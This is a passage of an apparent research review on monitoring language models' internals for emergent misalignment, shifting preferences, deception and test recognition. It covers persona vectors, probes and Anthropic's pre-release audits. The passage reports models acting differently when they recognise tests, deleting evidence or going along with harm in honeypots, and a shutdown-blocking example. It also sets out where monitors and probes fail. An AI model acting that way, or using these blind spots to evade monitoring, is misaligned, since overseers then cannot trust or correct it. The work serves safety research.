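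An internal signal could be valuable even if it doesn't appear before the misbehaviour does. Dubiński and colleagues could guess what would trigger the misbehaviour because they knew what was in the training data. OpenAI saw the feature rise on ordinary prompts that contained no trigger. If the same happens in models that misbehave only when triggered, a developer would have reason to search for a trigger without already knowing what it was.

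OpenAI's repair of a misaligned model hints that this might work. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.5% in 35 steps. The toxic persona feature became less active but didn't return to its original level. Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 examples of good chat. The models could then pass the standard questions, but they still misbehaved when a prompt contained code-related cues. The leftover activity in OpenAI's model might be a sign of the same hidden problem, or it might be harmless.

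### A feature chosen with hindsight

Wang and colleagues already knew which models were misaligned when they looked for a feature that distinguished them from healthy ones. With 2.1 million candidate features, some would separate the two groups by chance. If there were nine misaligned and nine healthy models, and every feature varied between them at random, a given feature would have a 1 in 48,620 chance of ranking all the misaligned models above all the healthy ones. We should therefore expect about 43 features to do so.

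Chance doesn't explain the steering results, though. If a feature only happened to differ between two groups of models, steering with it wouldn't be expected to make the original GPT-4o act like a villain. But a developer watching for an unknown change couldn't run that steering test in the same form.

The researchers tried to remove part of this advantage by ranking the features again using only 100 examples from each of the nine bad training sets and none of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the original ten features didn't make the top 1,000. Someone who read descriptions of the top 100 features would have seen all four and might well have been suspicious, but would also have had to consider the other 96. The ranking averaged over nine deliberately bad datasets, so it isn't clear how visible the features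 would be in one ordinary dataset with a few bad examples.

Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward for several reasons. The misbehaviour was already known, and a grading model could detect it easily. Fine-tuning was brief, so an SAE trained on the original model still fitted the new one. The training data was narrow and its effect prominent, so the relevant features were likely to be among those that changed most. A frontier model's training is longer and broader, and many features will change for harmless reasons.

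Later studies make it less likely that the finding is specific to GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active. Steering with single features made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and brought misaligned models back close to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the causal features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

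*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the problem of hindsight more directly by extracting a persona subspace, a small group of directions, before any misaligned version of the model exists. It compares the effects of intervening on this subspace and on random ones, and concludes that the persona subspace is a pre-existing cause of the misalignment, not just a description of the misaligned model. A developer could in principle choose such directions to monitor before training begins.

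The directions would also have to keep their meaning as training continued. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that trait directions taken from checkpoints early in pre-training could still steer the finished chat model. This is encouraging for the test of transfer, at least for traits that a model learns from human writing.

### The assistant feature that falls

Features that lose activity during fine-tuning may be as informative as those that gain it. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. The researchers increased the activity of each one in the misaligned models to see whether the models improved.

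The feature that had fallen most, which OpenAI calls the assistant persona feature, also had the strongest effect. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. The feature is active on explanatory and instructional text in web pages. In chats, it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is also the most active feature in the dictionary.

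Turning down the features that become less active during fine-tuning often did little to make a healthy model misaligned. By contrast, turning up the toxic persona feature can make a healthy model misaligned, and turning it down can make a misaligned model less so. OpenAI interprets the features that become less active as protecting against misalignment and those that become more active as driving it. Vetter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning suppressed features for the assistant's identity and for safety in open-weight models.

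OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona involves suppressing the default one. If so, monitoring the assistant feature would detect a wider range of changes than monitoring the toxic persona feature, since a fall would show that the model's usual character was weakening even if nobody had foreseen its replacement. It would also produce more false alarms. When the researchers turned the assistant feature down, a model that compared the answers described the resulting ones as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", so training a model to write better poetry might also cause a fall. A developer could check which features had risen at the same time to see whether the new character was harmful.

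### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method, by Runjin Chen and colleagues, that starts from the name of a trait instead of a misbehaving model. A developer supplies a word such as "sycophancy" and a description of it. An automated system writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and collects the model's responses. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

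v = (mean h over responses that show the trait) − (mean h over responses that don't)

The researchers focused on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, in two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. They confirmed by steering that each vector affects its trait. They found that the "evil" vector tends to become active before the model starts an evil response, which gives a short warning about that response.

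For changes during training, they measured how far fine-tuning moved the model along each vector. If we scale v to length 1, this is

shift = (mean h after training − mean h before training)·v

Suppose a model has only two activations, a trait's direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), and fine-tuning moves the average activations from (1, 0.5) to (2, 1.5). Each activation rises by 1, so the shift along v is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. *Persona vectors* reports that such shifts are strongly correlated with changes in the trait across models fine-tuned on different datasets, whether or not anyone intended the change. Some datasets changed models' character even though they looked unlikely to. Training on wrong answers to maths problems, for example, made models more evil and more sycophantic.

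The correlation compares models once fine-tuning is over, so it shows that the shift tracks the trait but not that it comes first.

### Forecasting a change before training starts

Chen and colleagues can also use a persona vector before training, on the data itself. For each training example, they compare the response in the dataset with the response the model would have given to the same prompt:

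projection difference = mean of (h for the dataset's response − h for the model's own response)·v

With the same v as before, suppose a dataset's responses have average activations of (2, 1) and the model's own have (1, 0.5). The projection difference is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. Another dataset with an average of (1.8, −0.1) differs from the model's own responses by almost as much, but its projection difference is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so it shouldn't affect the trait. Subtracting the model's own average helps remove the influence of the topic. Questions about murder may push every response towards "evil", including a detective's decent answer. Only the part the dataset adds would change the model.

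The measure predicted well which of the researchers' datasets would induce which traits. The researchers also tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots. They fine-tuned models on the conversations with the highest projection differences, those with the lowest, or a random selection. Models trained on the high group showed the trait more strongly than those trained on the random group, and models trained on the low group typically showed it less. This held even after another model removed the conversations that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining examples would have been hard for a person to spot. Requests for romantic role-play tended to activate the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged models to make things up.

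Wang and colleagues found a related way to forecast misalignment. They steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona and measured how well it then predicted the answers in each dataset. Steering made the wrong advice easier to predict and almost all the correct advice harder to predict. This helps explain why fine-tuning strengthens the feature, because playing a toxic character is one way for the model to reduce its training loss on bad advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's activations on a single test question before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

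These forecasts give the earliest warning of any method, since a developer can act before training has changed anything. But they apply most naturally to supervised fine-tuning, where the training responses exist in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the training responses itself during the run, so at the start they are the same as its own responses and the projection difference is zero. A developer could instead compare high-reward responses with low-reward ones, but would have to keep doing so throughout the run, because a model may discover a new way to cheat after thousands of steps.

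### Following a single run

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem and colleagues tracked models through training, which the mixture experiment didn't do. Every ten training steps, they measured four open models with seven to nine billion parameters along their seven fixed directions, which include honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Using runs on four datasets, they fitted a formula that estimates the current rate of misaligned answers from the seven readings. They tested it on three other datasets, counting a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The table compares their monitor with some alternatives.

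| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features of a small SAE | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector flagged nearly as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven directions together, but raised far more false alarms. The SAE's poor result is weak evidence about OpenAI's SAE, which has thousands of times as many features.

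The main monitor detected misalignment very accurately but gave almost no advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, four triggered the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% line, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four afterwards. The median lead was zero. The longest average lead was ten steps, for a Llama model trained on risky financial advice.

The design partly explains this, because Nghiem and colleagues fitted the formula to the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint and set the alarm at the same 6% threshold they used for the behaviour. Even a perfect version of their monitor would have sounded exactly when the behaviour crossed that threshold. They also took readings ten steps apart, which would hide any warning that came less than ten steps early. Fitting the formula to the rate 20 steps later might produce earlier alarms. All five of the safe checkpoints that the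 monitor wrongly flagged came from runs that later became dangerous, which gives this idea some support.

Other evidence suggests that there is something to detect before behaviour changes. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites a finding by Arnold and Lörch that behaviour changes well after a peak in the gradient norm, the overall size of the adjustment that training is making to the weights. Such a peak indicates that the model is learning something quickly, but not what it is learning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested the behaviour of large open models every few steps during 40 steps of training on insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before any emergent misalignment appeared. An internal signal could give early warning during that interval. However, a developer who tests behaviour this often can stop training before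 the misalignment appears, without looking at activations.

Nghiem and colleagues also checked whether their monitor responds to harmless training. They fine-tuned models on the same questions about extreme sports, using dangerous answers in half the runs and safe answers in the rest. Training on the safe answers moved the Llama model 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, so distance alone would have been a poor warning sign. The pattern across the seven directions still separated the two groups, and the monitor flagged 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

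This accuracy depended on fitting the monitor to examples of similar failures. When the researchers left out every dataset of harmful advice, the monitor still missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the extreme-sports data, the only remaining dataset that had made all four models dangerous, it missed 68%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. When the researchers adjusted all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, the readings reached full size within the first ten steps, so by the first checkpoint there was no gradual drift left to measure.

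## Comparisons across model sizes and generations

Fine-tuning experiments follow one model as its training data changes. Developers also need to know what changes between one model and the next, when the new model is larger or more capable and nobody has deliberately corrupted it. The new model may have more definite preferences, which would give a monitor more to detect. Separately, its internals may be easier or harder to read.

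### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wrote *Utility Engineering* to find out whether models' preferences are consistent with one another. They used 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between two at a time by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and in both orders, because a model's answers can vary.

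They then looked for the utilities that best explained the answers. In their formula, an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with a spread of σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the result to a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Suppose a model's average utility is 1.5 for a fall in global poverty, 0.5 for a kayak and −1 for a government shutdown, and every spread is 1. The denominator is then √2, or about 1.41. The model should choose the fall in poverty over the kayak 76% of the time, the kayak over the shutdown 86% of the time, and the fall in poverty over the shutdown 96% of the time.

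In practice, researchers know the percentages and have to work out the averages from them. If the spreads are fixed at 1, the first two percentages determine how far apart the three averages are. They therefore also predict the third percentage, and the model's answers could contradict that prediction. If the model usually chose the shutdown over the fall in poverty, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of averages could reproduce them. With 500 outcomes, the averages have to fit the percentages for 124,750 pairs.

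A model's preferences can also become more definite without changing order. If we halve the three averages, the ranking stays the same but the percentages fall to 64%, 70% and 81%. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measures decisiveness by averaging |2P − 1| over all pairs, which gives 0 for complete indifference and 1 for perfectly consistent choices. Our model scores 0.72 with the original averages and 0.43 with the halved ones. If a new model scored higher than the old one, a developer would still have to compare their rankings to find out whether the new model favoured anything different.

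Mazeika and colleagues compared models by their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Models with higher scores were more decisive, and fitted utilities predicted their choices better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), whereas random choices would produce cycles in 25%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

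More capable models were more opposed to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed. This resembles the drive to protect one's goals that Omohundro predicted, but the researchers say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. More capable models were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, so the trends don't all point towards danger.

### Objections and replications

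In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models survey questions about values. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the same survey. Khan et al. also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* don't replicate when indifference is an allowed answer.

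Mazeika and colleagues found order effects too, but interpret them as a way of expressing indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference, and utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted other choices better. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them, added typing errors or placed them after long software logs.

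I think this answers the objection about order well, but the one about indifference less well. Forced choices may exaggerate the strength of a model's preferences, because a model might reliably choose one of two outcomes it would call equal if given that option. The wording checks also covered only two models, so they can't be used to judge whether preferences become more stable as models grow.

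In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the claim about scale. They arranged seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from least to most attractive, then had models compare every version with 30 other statements. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met this condition, although the models chose the better of two versions about 97% of the time when they compared them directly.

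The medium version of GPT-5.4 was more coherent than both the small and large versions. With written reasoning turned off, the small, medium and large versions passed 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% of the time. With reasoning on, they passed 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6% of the time, so the small version with reasoning was more coherent than the large version without it.

The test is harsh because each win rate comes from 20 answers, so a single changed answer can make a sequence fail. It is also too lenient on a model that doesn't respond to the improvements at all, since a flat win rate passes. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score and notably flat curves. Ajayi and colleagues add that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

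Both earlier studies asked about hypothetical outcomes, whereas *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) had 20 models from ten developers choose a task and start work on it. When the tasks were Quora questions, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles). The correlation for cycles was still −0.60 after the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured tasks in one position. With professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

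Models also showed a preference that looks more like a drive. They could choose, for example, to put 10 or 20 words in alphabetical order, or to write a shorter or longer list of metaphors. They tended to choose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this gap was larger in more capable models. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, so they probably didn't train this preference in on purpose. But the models came from different developers and differed in much more than capability, so the trend doesn't show one system changing over time.

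A stable ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices, averaged over seven recent models. However, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues report that attempts in that study to use these preferences to get better work out of the models had no reliable effect. Overall, the evidence suggests that more capable models usually answer simple comparisons more consistently, but it is much weaker evidence that they have stronger drives.

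### Reading preferences from activations

Preferences could be useful for early warning if a monitor could read them without asking the model thousands of questions. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from a model's activations. The probes were more accurate on larger models, as expected from Omohundro's argument. But larger models' choices were also easier to predict without using activations, so the increase in accuracy alone doesn't show that larger models represent their preferences more explicitly. In the largest models, the probes nearly matched the directly fitted utilities, which is better evidence that they do.

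Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested whether such a direction affects choices. They fitted probes to the task preferences of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. On new tasks, predicted utilities correlated with fitted utilities at 0.87 and 0.94. They then steered Gemma by adding the direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. Gemma's chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign of the steering.

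The probe's readings also changed when a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona. The probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones for the ordinary assistant, but 1.15 points below them for the evil persona. A probe that used only a separate model's representation of the text did not show this reversal. This is encouraging for monitoring, because a probe fitted before a model's preferences change could still register the new ones. However, the probe's predictions correlated only weakly (0.24) with the evil persona's own preferences.

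The same direction can represent different things in different characters. Adding it made the evil persona more evil but did not measurably do so for the ordinary assistant. A developer would therefore have to check which tasks scored highly, since a rise in the average score wouldn't show whether the model had become keener on harmless work or on harm.

### Why larger models may be both easier and harder to monitor

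*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) compared deception probes on six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers had each model write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained a probe on the last token's activations to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was at chance for the models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70% to 80% for the larger non-reasoning models. The paper reports more than 90% for reasoning models, but it tested only two, and the figure seems to come from the one with seven billion parameters.

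They also counted how many directions carried information about deception. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted another to what remained, repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for a model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 for both the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and the 14-billion-parameter ordinary model.

Higher accuracy is good for a monitor, but more directions could make a fixed probe more likely to fail as the model changes. Suppose two activations both rise from about 0 to about 1 when a model deceives, and the first is much less noisy. A probe will rely almost entirely on the first. If later training stops that activation from rising, the second will still rise when the model deceives, but the old probe will score the model as honest. With more directions, a model can change in more ways that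 keep the information somewhere the probe doesn't measure.

A developer could use the extra directions as backups, by running several probes that rely on different directions and investigating when the probes start to disagree. It isn't clear how much this would help, because the counting method finds directions that a classifier can use, and the model may not use most of them. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which leave more room for directions that a classifier can use but the model may not.

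The rise in accuracy has other possible explanations too. A small model may not know which answer is wrong, so its activations would differ little between right and wrong arguments. It may also follow instructions poorly. A checking model classed 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a wrong argument may not produce true deception. Their result shows that this difference is easier to detect in larger models, but it does not show that hidden aims are also easier to detect.

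### Evaluation awareness in open models

A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, so developers want to know whether this ability, called evaluation awareness, grows with model size. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) introduced a probe for it. The probe's direction is the difference between the model's average activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about ordinary use. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the signal grows with model size as a power law, which would allow forecasts for larger models.

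There are reasons to doubt the curve. The researchers left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow it, because of concerns that those models had seen test data in training. They also reported each model's score at its best layer and counted any AUROC above or below 0.5 as a signal. Larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score by luck.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) included Qwen and tested more sizes in each family. He found no sign that the Qwen models had memorised the test. He also asked each model directly whether prompts came from a test or from ordinary use, where guessing would score 50%. The table gives some of his results, with depth measured from the first layer (near 0%) to the last (100%).

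| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 50.7% |

The signal weakened with size in Gemma and rose and fell in Qwen. In both families, the best layer moved from near the end of the network to much nearer the start as models grew, so a developer who kept reading the same relative depth in a larger model could miss the strongest signal. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the context of a prompt more abstractly and at an earlier stage. I doubt this for the two largest Qwen models, because their best layers are at a depth of 2% or 3%, where a network has barely begun to combine the words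 of a prompt, so the probe may be detecting vocabulary.

Qwen 2.5 3B gives a probe one of the clearest signals but does no better than guessing when asked. Activations can therefore contain information that is missing from a model's answers. For models that reason in writing, developers can also read the chain of thought. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, reading it caught trained liars better than any probe did. If newer models wrote less of their reasoning down, developers would need internal monitoring more, but that wouldn't make the probes more accurate.

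### Using a probe on the next model

Few researchers have tested whether a probe built for one version of a model works on the next. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) identifies only one earlier direct test, which found that probes fitted to base models often work on their chat versions. Tsatsos fitted probes to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

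Training had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC changed by no more than about 0.03 on the main test. In a simplified example, harmful and harmless requests differ by (1, 0) in the base model, and the probe uses only the first number. Rotating this difference by 30 degrees changes it to (0.87, 0.5). The probe still measures a gap of 0.87, which is enough to rank requests almost as well as before, provided that scores within each group don't become more spread out.

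These probes detected harmful user requests, and the result may not extend to detecting what a model is trying to do. The probes also relied partly on alarming language. On a second set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but weren't. Even if the AUROC stays stable, the alarm threshold may need resetting, as the Apollo probe's did on models trained to lie.

Tsatsos couldn't test training that used only reinforcement learning, because the available checkpoints had barely changed from their base models. The results therefore don't cover the kind of training in which a model is most likely to discover a new way to earn reward.

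Other tools have had mixed results. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes the tuned lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into a guess at the next word. A lens trained on a LLaMA model worked about as well on Vicuna, a chat model made from it, as one trained on Vicuna itself. Tsatsos cites similar success for a sparse autoencoder on Mistral 7B, but a poor result on a small Gemma model. He also cites evidence that features stay relevant after chat training but become active in different patterns. That would be a problem for a monitor that treats a change in a feature's activity as a warning.

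Steering seems to transfer less completely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports on steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. Vectors trained on chat models gave the related base models only 28% to 38% of the improvement that the base models' own vectors gave. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) proposes measuring the two kinds of transfer separately. For probes, it uses the share of above-chance AUROC that survives:

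share kept = (AUROC of the transferred probe − 0.5) ÷ (AUROC of the new model's own probe − 0.5)

If the transferred probe scores 0.7 and the new model's own probe scores 0.9, the share is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or one half. Calculating this share requires labelled examples from the new model, so it is a way to check a monitor after the fact.

A probe trained on one model has to be translated before it can work on a model of a different size. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) learns a mapping between the activations of two models. A probe transferred from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter model was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. The researchers also transferred directions that control the language of a response from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one, which worked well for some languages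 and poorly for others.

The hardest case is a new generation that a developer trains from scratch, because its internal layout need not match the old model's. In the sleeper-agent research, probe directions worked across agents with different hidden goals only when the agents shared a base model. A learned mapping between the old and new models might let an old probe work on the new one, but it wouldn't help if the new model had split the concept that the probe tracked into several.

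## Internal checks of frontier models before release

Since September 2025, Anthropic has examined the internals of several frontier models, the most capable of their time, before releasing them. It publishes the results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany its new models.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5: an early checkpoint against the final model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believed to be the first audit of a frontier language model's internals before release. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They confirmed that it reconstructed other checkpoints' activations about as well. They then ranked its features by how much their average activity rose between an early checkpoint and the final model, separately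 for each of several sets of prompts.

Four of the sets were honeypots, simulated situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In a typical one, the model works as an agent inside a company and has a chance to delete incriminating files or blackmail someone. The table shows how four features ranked among those that rose most on each set. A dash means the feature was outside the top ten.

| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
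|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |

The final model seems to have represented these situations as artificial more strongly than the early checkpoint did. On the synthetic honeypots, the researchers measured these representations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the increase.

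The same top-ten lists contained features for word fragments, colons in data files, JavaScript code and sexual role-play, so the researchers had to judge which increases mattered. They had reason to pick the features about fakery because statements that the model was being tested had also become more frequent in its outputs during training. A developer without that clue might have passed over those features.

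The results also depended on the prompts. Features hardly changed on random documents of the kind used in pre-training. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but mostly in ways related to conversation formatting. A developer who monitored only neutral prompts like these would probably have missed the finding.

Among the features that became less active on the honeypots, the most notable were one for mystical, often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes these declines as a sign of real improvement. The researchers found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but they warn that this doesn't rule out deception.

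They also compared what the models were inclined to write. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher score makes the token more likely. The researchers exaggerated the difference between two models with the formula

amplified score = new score + α·(new score − old score)

If the word "test" scores 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, α = 1 gives it a score of 3. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, and Sonnet 4.5 made remarks about being tested more frequent and often earlier. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 showed no suspicion but the amplified model did. Amplification also made the model blunter, and Anthropic suggests that pushing its training against sycophancy too far could make models rude. The method could therefore roughly forecast the effects of more of the same training.

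### Suppressing the recognition of tests

To find out whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers collected 14 directions that might represent it. Four were the features in the table, and six were other features for concepts such as fantasy and living in a simulation. The last four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing an AI being tested and one describing an AI having a conversation. They subtracted each direction in turn while the model worked through 100 synthetic honeypots.

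With no directions subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in more than 80% of the honeypots and never took the misaligned action. Subtracting any of the 14 directions made these remarks less common. Some directions raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8% or 9%, though most gave rates between 0% and 5%. Subtracting ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model's internals is unlikely to explain the rise by itself.

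In one honeypot, the model has been secretly sharing a company's techniques with students, and a scan is about to expose it. Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the evidence and didn't mention a test. It deleted the files when the testing direction was subtracted. Anthropic takes this as a hint that unstated recognition of the test contributed to the original refusal. But the altered model deleted the files without writing out any reasoning about it, so the intervention may simply have impaired its reasoning.

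The effect varied between tests. On 50 research-sabotage prompts, where Sonnet 4.5 always remarked on being tested, misaligned actions rose from none to one or a few. An increase of one could easily be chance. On the financial-crimes test, where it made such remarks only 10% of the time, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero. Even the highest rates on the honeypots were below Sonnet 4's ordinary rate of about 11%.

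The researchers also suppressed these directions during longer automated audits. In one, the model managed a mine, with instructions to maximise production but put responsible conduct first. It normally recognised the test and declined to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it carried on after learning that contaminated water had poisoned villagers. In most of the new misbehaviour, as in this case, the model went along with a harmful situation without pursuing aims of its own.

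These features would be poor at flagging individual misaligned actions. Among 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier checkpoint, the researchers examined those that did not mention a test. The features' activity predicted which of these responses were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests had become more prominent during training and influenced some of its behaviour, even when the model didn't mention being tested. Anthropic found no evidence that the model wanted to fool its evaluators, and suggested that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. It recommended making audits of models' internals a standard part of safety testing before release.

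### A belief about the situation

The audit is a real case in which a developer tracked an internal change between two points in a frontier model's training. But the change was in a belief about the situation, and a change in beliefs can alter what a system does while its drives stay the same. For example, Planner stops blocking a shutdown that it believes is a ten-minute pause.

Such a change can make a model look better behaved than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. Then

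observed rate = (share of scenarios taken as real) × (rate of misbehaviour in those)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If it recognises 20% of the scenarios at an early checkpoint, evaluators see it misbehave in 0.8 × 10% = 8% of them. If it recognises 90% at a later checkpoint, they see misbehaviour in only 0.1 × 10% = 1%, although the model would treat real situations exactly as before.

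Suppressing the model's recognition of tests is an attempt to measure the second factor directly. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed it in the earlier checkpoint, misaligned actions increased more than when they suppressed it in the final model, in some cases to above Sonnet 4's rate. They infer that training also improved the model in ways unrelated to recognising tests. This seems reasonable, but the comparison may overstate the improvement, because the suppression removed almost all remarks about testing from the earlier checkpoint and was apparently less complete in the final model.

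The audit doesn't measure lead time. The model's remarks also increased during training, and comparing features at two checkpoints can't show which increase came first. Anthropic thinks the ability to recognise tests may have existed near the start of post-training and simply become more prominent later. One reason is that the UK's AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to.

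### Claude Opus 4.5: quiet features and rising remarks

Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the synthetic honeypots. It removed such scenarios from training for Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, because it suspected they taught the model to expect tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports mixed results. When the AI Security Institute tested an early version with reasoning turned on, the model mentioned being tested in 17.1% of scenarios, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. By the end of training, the rate had risen to about Sonnet 4.5's level.

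Anthropic judges that recognition of tests influenced Opus 4.5 less than Sonnet 4.5, though it used somewhat different directions and tests for the two models. Suppressing this recognition in Opus 4.5 raised misbehaviour modestly in automated audits, where random features had a similar but weaker effect. Two of the three agentic honeypot tests showed no change, and blackmail increased slightly.

The researchers again looked for features that had changed during post-training, this time using a dictionary of about three million. On prompts where a developer tells the model to mislead users, features for prompt injections became more active. (A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page.) The model may have learned to refuse these requests by treating them as similar to injections. On the agentic honeypots, features for storytelling became more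 active and several for harmful content became less active. Anthropic says the significance is unclear, but that the model may have come to treat the scenarios as low-stakes stories.

The card lists features that the researchers found notable and interpretable among the ten that rose most on each set. This is a sensible use of limited time, but an unfamiliar drive might well appear as a feature that nobody could interpret, or one outside the top ten.

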